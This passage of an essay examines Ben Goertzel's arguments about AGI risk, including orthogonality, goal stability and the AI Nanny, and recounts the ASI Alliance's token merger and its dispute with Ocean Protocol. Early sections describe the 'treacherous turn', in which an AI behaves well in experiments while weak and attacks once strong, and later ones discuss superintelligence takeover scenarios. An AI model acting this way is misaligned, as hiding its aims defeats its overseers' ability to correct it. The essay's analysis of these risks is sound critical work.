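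Defenders of the Scary Idea replied that Goertzel also needs his AI's goals to be right before it becomes too powerful to correct, so the dispute is over how precise those goals must be. They added that an AI with vague, drifting goals might build a successor with fixed ones, making permanent whatever goals it had at the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later described a problem with learning from early systems, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) answered that there was no reason to think this especially likely and that researchers could look for it in experiments. But an AI planning such a turn would have a reason to behave well in those experiments.

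In 2010 Goertzel named Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea. Five years later he considered Bostrom's book a more rigorous version of the idea than the institute had produced.

Goertzel is right that "possible" doesn't mean "likely", but this doesn't settle what to do. A one in ten chance of extinction is not "highly likely", yet most people would still try hard to avoid it. His case for going ahead also needs the claim that humanity may be in greater danger without AGI. He believes this because he doubts that unaided humans can handle the other technologies they are developing. He also thinks delay harms people, and he compared holding back AGI over speculative fears to "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, agreed that humanity was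 on a risky course but disagreed about whether building AGI without a proof of safety would make things better or worse.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could, for instance, devote itself to making paperclips. If the thesis is true, nobody can assume that a mind will become kind simply by becoming more intelligent.

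Goertzel objects that the thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. In his 2015 review he wrote that physics allows a person's head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, but nobody spends much time worrying about it. He argues that people won't choose AIs at random from all possible minds, but will build them out of human culture and then teach them.

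Shapira got Goertzel to separate three questions: whether a highly intelligent AI with terrible values could exist, whether such AIs are common among possible minds, and whether people will actually build one. Goertzel thinks the answer to the first is probably yes, is less sure about the second, and considers the third the important one. He therefore accepts the thesis more or less as Bostrom stated it, even though he calls it "very dishonest and misleading". He rejects its use as evidence that disaster is likely.

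Besides orthogonality, Bostrom relies on "instrumental convergence", the thesis that things such as survival and resources help with many different goals, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Goertzel compares this to a dog assuming that future super-dogs will mainly want sex, meat and fields to run in. He argues that in a struggle between AIs, the winners might be those that don't care about preserving their identity or goals, because they would be free to create stronger successors of any kind.

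This argument is a problem for Goertzel's hope of a benevolent superintelligence, because if competition favours AIs that abandon their goals, they could abandon compassion too. He thinks simple competition between superintelligences is unlikely, but he worries about an arms race on the way to superintelligence, in which American and Chinese AGIs each have to modify themselves faster than the other.

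### The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

In a 2023 *Time* article quoted by Skeptic, Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI, under anything like current circumstances, is that everyone on Earth will die. He and his colleague Nate Soares argued the same in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel replied that they treat intelligence as pure optimisation, the relentless pursuit of a goal. He prefers the idea of "open-ended intelligence", which he took from the researchers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas and explored in *The Consciousness Explosion*. An open-ended intelligence is a self-organising system with two drives, one to maintain itself and the other to grow beyond what it has been. Goertzel thinks such a mind would tend towards complexity and nuance as it improved itself. He says a superintelligence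 could understand the universe deeply and still pursue one foolish goal, but that there is no good reason to expect this. Even if he is right, such a mind would not necessarily be kind to us, because its many interests might not include us.

He also offers evidence that intelligence and good values go together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. But the fact that mammals nurse their young, rather than their intelligence, could explain much of their compassion. Octopuses also seem to be an exception to the pattern, since they are intelligent but sometimes eat each other.

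Goertzel's other evidence is that training can influence the values of language models. This supports his view that people can shape an AI's values, but not his view that intelligence favours good ones. If developers can train the same model to be either helpful or malicious, its intelligence does not determine which it becomes.

One reader commenting on the essay pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel is working on a different kind of system, Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, partly because he thinks it will be more capable of deliberate kindness. He could therefore agree with them about the large companies' methods and still defend his own. He also argues that AI would be safer if many people controlled it rather than one company.

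### Forecasts and stable goals

Goertzel told Shapira that he expects human-level AGI around 2029, perhaps as early as 2027 or as late as 2032. The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the same date in 2005, based on trends in computing power, but did not expect the Singularity until 2045. Goertzel expects a much shorter gap, because an AGI could make its own software ten or a hundred times more efficient without new hardware. He predicts significantly superhuman AI within six to twelve months of AGI, and far more powerful systems a year or two after that. His forecasting record is mixed. Around 2007 he gave talks on reaching human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try", and he now says humanity didn't try.

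When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel answered that nobody has a rational way to estimate it and offered "π percent" because pi is a nice number. He would still double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, because he believes his own group would finish first. His answer depends heavily on that belief, since if a large company or a government finished first, doubling the speed would bring forward the outcome he fears most.

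They also discussed whether a kind AI would stay kind as it rewrote itself. In 2015 Goertzel agreed that an AI with human-friendly goals would probably lose them eventually if it could modify itself freely. He now has a mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence with the right architecture would probably keep such goals. The argument uses fixed points, which are states that a process leaves unchanged. Informally, the superintelligence could simulate the effects of changes to its code and reject any that would make it less compassionate, so its compassionate goals would tend to persist.

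An AGI at roughly human level could not run such simulations nearly as well, and Goertzel has no comparable result for it. He has also tried and failed to convince himself that an AI that starts out nasty would become kind. The foresight from such simulations could also help a cruel superintelligence stay cruel. His argument therefore applies only to an AI that is already superintelligent and kind, but he thinks the greatest danger comes earlier, between the first AGI and superintelligence.

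His team has already met a small version of the problem in OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that can rewrite its own code while talking to a user. It sometimes misunderstood what people wanted and occasionally disabled itself. The team changed it to test modifications on a copy first. This should catch changes that stop it working, but it might miss changes that worsen its values, because the copy could still run well.

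### Trust between unequals

Shapira argued that humans and superintelligences would share the same "game board", so one side's success could mean the other's failure. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter at every playground game, but that this hardly sums up his life. The example does little to support his case, because he already loves his daughter. The usual fear, as Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* summarises it, is that humans are made of atoms that a superintelligence could use for something else. It could do so without hating anyone or caring about winning.

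The argument that trust is efficient does not remove this fear, because it works between equals but can fail when one side is helpless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equals deal with each other repeatedly, and each earns 3 points a round while they cooperate. If one cheats, it earns 5 points once, but the other then stops cooperating and each earns only 1 point a round. The cheat is ahead after one round, but after three it has 7 points instead of 9. Two selfish agents who expect to go on dealing with each other therefore do better by cooperating. Now suppose the victim is too weak to respond, and the cheat can use what it took to earn 4 points in every later round. After three rounds it has 13 points instead of 9, and the gain from cheating keeps growing.

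As an economist might object, the weak usually have something to trade. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because it frees her to operate. But the secretary needs land for food and housing, and a purely selfish superintelligence would take that land if it could get more from it than from his work.

A better reply is that AIs might judge each other by how they treat the weak, since one that betrayed humans might also betray its peers. This could protect us, especially if every AI feared meeting a stronger one. But the protection isn't very reliable, since people don't usually trust each other less for eating chickens.

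Goertzel's argument does not ultimately depend on trade. When Shapira suggested that a mindplex of selfish AIs might not help much, he agreed, and said he expected the individual AIs to care about sentient beings if people built them properly. He also granted that a mindplex could be malevolent. Cooperation would make AIs more effective whether they meant to help us or harm us. Humans who joined a mindplex might come to share its members' trust, but the safety of legacy humans, who would remain outside, would depend on whether those members already cared about them.

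## The ASI Alliance: what it takes from Goertzel's philosophy

The ASI Alliance is Goertzel's largest attempt to prevent a few parties from controlling superintelligence. It works on decentralised AI, which uses blockchains and tokens to spread hardware, code and control among many parties. Three projects agreed to form it in March 2024. Goertzel's SingularityNET runs a marketplace for AI services, Fetch.ai provides software agents that act for their users, and Ocean Protocol runs an exchange for data. Each had its own token, a tradable digital asset that customers used to pay for its services. In *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), Fetch.ai announced that the three tokens would merge into one, with a combined value of about $7.5 billion. Goertzel became chief executive, and Fetch.ai's founder, Humayun Sheikh, became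 chairman. CUDOS, which provides computing power, joined that September.

### Ocean's exit

The Alliance's members merged their tokens but remained separate organisations. Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (2024) compared the Alliance to a joint venture in which each foundation kept its own staff, money and legal independence. The members had few binding obligations to work together, and the firm's lawyers saw no assurance that they would.

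Ocean left on 9 October 2025. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that Ocean wanted independent funding and control over its own token. It planned to use some of its profits to buy back and destroy OCEAN tokens, reducing the supply. *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026) quotes harsher complaints from Ocean's public account of its departure. Ocean said that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert all the OCEAN in its treasury into Fetch.ai's token, FET, and it called the Alliance's governance "administratively heavy, slow, and prioritizing show over practical product development". Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this.

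The remaining members accused Ocean in turn. In ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the directors gave their preliminary view that Ocean had breached its contracts with the other two founders. They also said its conduct had hurt the token's price, and they suspended the tool for exchanging OCEAN for FET. A second statement, ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, concerns 661 million OCEAN tokens that oceanDAO had converted into about 286 million FET at the fixed exchange rate in July 2025. Ocean says oceanDAO is independent of it. The Alliance replies that the founders had earmarked these tokens for community incentives, and asks who voted to convert and sell them. Legal proceedings had begun by the time it posted this statement.

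As of mid-2026 the members were SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS. The ASI Alliance's *Team* page lists Goertzel as chief executive and Sheikh as chairman. It also lists Matt Hawkins, the founder of CUDOS, and Janet Adams, SingularityNET's chief operating officer.

### The Alliance's aims and the manifesto

The ASI Alliance says on its documentation site that AI must be "built for the benefit of all sentient beings". This is close to the manifesto, in which a Cosmist pursues joy, growth and choice for all beings. But in their first announcement, the founders promised only a superintelligence that "benefits humanity". The difference matters to Goertzel, who wants to build superhuman minds partly for their own sake. The wider aim is not unique to Cosmism. Buddhists have wished for the good of all sentient beings for centuries, and the Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 advocated the well-being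 of all sentience.

In the same announcement, the founders promised people "freedom of choice" over their own data and AI. The manifesto's idea of choice is far broader and includes whether to remain human. The announcement is mostly about property and privacy. It doesn't mention joy, and the growth it describes is that of the AI industry and the Alliance.

In describing its research lab, the ASI Alliance says the path to superintelligence "must not be monopolized by a select few". A reader of Goertzel's blog gave him a similar warning in 2010, about a small group using intelligent machines to enslave everyone else. The lab's mission statement also covers science, education and healthcare. Neither the mission statement nor the founding announcement mentions Cosmism, uploading or merging with machines.

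The most explicit link to the philosophy is in a 2024 press release, reposted by Visionary Finance, for a party in Antalya celebrating both the Alliance and *The Consciousness Explosion*. The release called the book "a visionary road map of how to achieve a benevolent AGI" and said the book's credos aligned with the Alliance's "constitution and business rationale". It did not specify which credos matched which parts of the constitution. Publicity for a book launch is weak evidence of the ideas an organisation is based on, and the founders had announced their aims about two months before the book came out.

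### The argument for haste

Goertzel's case for a project like the Alliance connects it to his philosophy more closely than the slogans do. He argues in the manifesto (pp. 269–271) that many parties, often military ones, are building powerful technologies without coordination, and that people with benevolent aims should move fast because nobody can stop them all. A year later, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) wrote that he did not expect restraint to work. If the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he argued, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

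This is a good reason to doubt that one country's pause would hold, but it doesn't show that hurrying helps. Suppose a benevolent group is six years from AGI and a military one is five. If the benevolent group publishes work that saves both groups two years, the military group still finishes first, and everyone has two years less to prepare. Hurrying improves the outcome only if the benevolent group gains more from its work than its rivals do, which is harder to arrange when the work is open.

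### The argument against sole control

The second step is that no person or company can be trusted with AGI. Goertzel gave a psychological version of this claim in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the leading AI companies to slow down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that models were improving so fast that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) agreed that the risks were real and that companies were not taking enough care. He also thought their leaders' sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism.

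His explanation begins with evolution. Competition between individuals favoured selfishness, while competition between tribes favoured sacrifice for the group, so humans inherited both motives. They could balance them fairly well in small bands where everyone knew everyone. In a society of millions, a person's interests often conflict with the society's. People then protect themselves from the conflict by believing they handle it better than they do. On this account, a company's leader can be sincerely mistaken about his own motives.

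Goertzel also thinks that every mind has the two drives of open-ended intelligence, to maintain itself and to grow, and that evil arises when either becomes excessive. For instance, too much self-protection makes a mind's boundaries confining, and too much self-transformation leads to grandiosity. The usual cause is struggle over limited resources. Since this can happen to any person, company or nation (he says it has happened to him more than once), he rejects the idea that the task is to get AGI "into the right hands".

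If no one can be relied on to keep using AGI well, it makes sense to build it openly and spread control over it. Goertzel said much the same at the Alliance's launch, in the press release printed as ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024). He called it "imperative" that no party "with their own biased interests" own and control AGI.

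This fits awkwardly with the argument that benevolent people should hurry, which assumes that we can tell who they are. Goertzel could answer that a project is benevolent because of how it shares power, whoever its members are. But his theory also gives a reason to worry about sharing power. If struggle over limited resources pushes people out of balance, a world with many AGI developers competing for chips, money and users could produce more evil than a world with few. The fight between Ocean and its partners over tokens is a small example of such a struggle.

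People have long argued for dividing power without relying on any of this theory. James Madison defended the separation of powers in 1788 by arguing that men are not angels. But a constitution relies on courts and police to restrain anyone who breaks it. A blockchain can enforce rules about tokens, but it can't stop someone from copying an open AI system and running it privately with different goals.

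### The AI Nanny

Goertzel had earlier considered almost the opposite solution. The manifesto contains the idea of an "AI babysitter", and his 2011 essay described an "AI Nanny". The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge force of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals, from rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and from doing anything a strong majority of humans would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. In the meantime, people could work out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

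He came to the idea "gradually and reluctantly" and compared it to government, which he dislikes but considers necessary. The following year he developed it in the journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, which also considered a Nanny that would prevent a Singularity forever.

Goertzel's cases for haste and for an AI Nanny start from nearly the same premises, which aren't enough to choose between them. The premises are that nobody can halt technology and that small groups can do more and more damage with fewer resources. In the manifesto he concluded that good people should hurry, but in 2011 he concluded that humanity might need an AI Nanny to slow everyone down, because it would be easier to build than an AI likely to bring about a good Singularity.

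Installing the Nanny would also take an extraordinary concentration of power. Goertzel admitted that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do, or some party would have to act without asking everyone else's permission. When people objected that the Nanny might become a dictator, he replied that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not a law of intelligent systems. His 2026 theory applies to every mind, which makes that reply harder to defend. He could still say that the Nanny would keep its balance because it would have no equals to struggle with, but the people building it would have many rivals.

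Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully superintelligent AI friendly. Goertzel's partial answer was that an AI barred from radically rewriting itself would avoid the problem of preserving its goals through such changes. It would still need the right goals to begin with, and he conceded that specifying them was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution".

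A Cosmist could support either project. The Nanny would restrict growth and choice for up to two centuries in the hope of more of both later, while the Alliance tries to avoid that restriction and accepts more risk. Cosmism supplies the values for this decision but not how much weight to give each one, so Goertzel's preference for decentralisation has to come from his judgement of people and politics.

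### The other founders' reasons

Sheikh gave more practical reasons for the merger. He wanted to combine the three platforms so that developers and users could deal with each other without going through large companies, and he expected this to improve privacy and trust. Pon, Ocean's chief executive at the time, emphasised a full set of technologies that could compete globally, with the token as "the native currency for the machine economy". ITWeb Africa printed statements from Sheikh, Pon and Goertzel, but none from Trent McConaghy, Ocean's other co-founder on the council. The release says only that McConaghy, Goertzel and Sheikh had long focused on achieving AGI.

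Two of the Alliance's three "core tenets" are largely commercial. One promises practical AI tools for businesses and users today, and the other proposes to use the size of the merged token to secure chips and energy. The third is to build a decentralised superintelligence that benefits humanity. Fetch.ai's announcement supports this goal by pointing to the speed of progress and the danger of monopoly, and warns that users could lose their accounts, followers and intellectual property. Someone who had never heard of Cosmism, or who rejected panpsychism, could accept all of this.

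Goertzel's influence is clearer in the software. Hyperon, his successor to OpenCog, uses a programming language called MeTTa. Contracts on ASI:Chain, the Alliance's planned blockchain, will use the same language, and he has said this is no coincidence. The Alliance gives his research programme money, publicity and somewhere to run its software. His philosophy explains why he wants to build a superhuman mind, but his partners can have other reasons for helping.

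### Bad actors and large holders

The most obvious objection to building AGI in the open is that it arms people who want to do harm. Goertzel described this danger himself in 2011, when he asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining terrorists. If anyone can download a powerful AI, such a group can too, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

Defenders of openness answer that secrecy leaves the same power with governments and companies, which may also abuse it, and that open systems help defenders as well as attackers. This answer is reasonable for software, where one person who finds a flaw can send a repair to millions of machines, but less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update. Open code also spreads power less evenly than it seems, since those with the most computing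 power can do the most with it. The Alliance's plan to pool chips and energy addresses this, but the Alliance would have to match the resources of some of the world's richest companies.

Under rules proposed in 2024, the Alliance could add a member or create more tokens only with the approval of two-thirds of its council, a majority vote of token holders and ratification by the member foundations. Token holders' votes would be counted by token rather than by person, so the largest holders would have the most influence. Nine wallets that each held 6% of the voting tokens could outvote more than 200,000 others.

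The council and the foundations could block a decision that a few large holders forced through, but they also concentrate power in a small group. Mayer Brown warned that a handful of people with the keys to a shared wallet often control such organisations in practice, and that the Alliance's council and foundations had no fiduciary duty to token holders. Ocean had joined without asking its holders, whereas Fetch.ai held three votes and SingularityNET required a supermajority. The Alliance has since raised similar questions about oceanDAO, asking it who chose its keyholders and when its members last voted.

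Goertzel can fairly reply that users of the large companies' AI have no vote. The Alliance is more open, since anyone can buy a token. But most people own no tokens and most sentient beings can't own them, so the project is still far from being controlled by everyone it is supposed to benefit.

### Bold claims and the state of Hyperon

Critics also object that an organisation with a token to sell has a reason to exaggerate. One example is the 2024 statement that Hyperon was partly "self-aware". A program can be self-aware in the modest sense that it keeps a model of itself or can inspect its own code, but many buyers would take the statement as a claim about consciousness. Goertzel's panpsychism adds to the confusion, since he holds that even a rock has some awareness.

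Fetch.ai's figures also look doubtful. It has advertised 2.7 to 3 million agents, but Hayes cites an audit by Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha that found about 36,000 active in the network's register, a little over 1% of the advertised number. The article's byline describes Hayes as a "Forkast mind", so an AI may have written it. The larger figure appears to include agents that people had only listed in the marketplace. The network does have real users, with more than 34 million transactions in 2025.

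Companies that sell shares also exaggerate, and Goertzel made optimistic forecasts years before he had a token, so the token can't be the whole explanation. But shareholders usually have legal rights to information and can hold directors to their duties. Token holders often have neither protection, so they are more exposed if they believe a claim that turns out to be false.

The most damaging objection to the Alliance's strategy is that the large laboratories have moved ahead with a different approach. At the launch in 2024, Goertzel said he wanted a decentralised system with "globally-superior capabilities" in areas such as logical and scientific reasoning. It would be "neural-symbolic", combining neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit logic. He thought it might have a far greater impact than large language models.

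The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, has since described progress on the other route. Its September 2026 assessment reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company said that a more capable internal model generated the proof and that Astra helped to formalise and check it. The proof had not yet been independently reviewed.

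Hyperon is at a much earlier stage. The ASI Alliance calls its architecture and code the world's most mature for AGI outside deep neural networks, but gives no test scores to support this. In July 2026, ASI:Chain was still a network for developers and not ready for public use.

Goertzel could offer a partial reply. The AGI Society notes that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the abilities they have proposed. Astra's success is also little evidence of whether it would be kind, and concern about kindness is one of his reasons for preferring Hyperon. The Alliance could still be useful if Hyperon failed, since a decentralised network can run other people's open models.

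None of these replies is enough to save the argument for haste, because it depends on the benevolent group having a realistic chance of finishing first. Goertzel still expects his group to do so. If he is wrong, the Alliance's best contribution may be to spread access to systems that others have built, and that would rely on much less of his philosophy.
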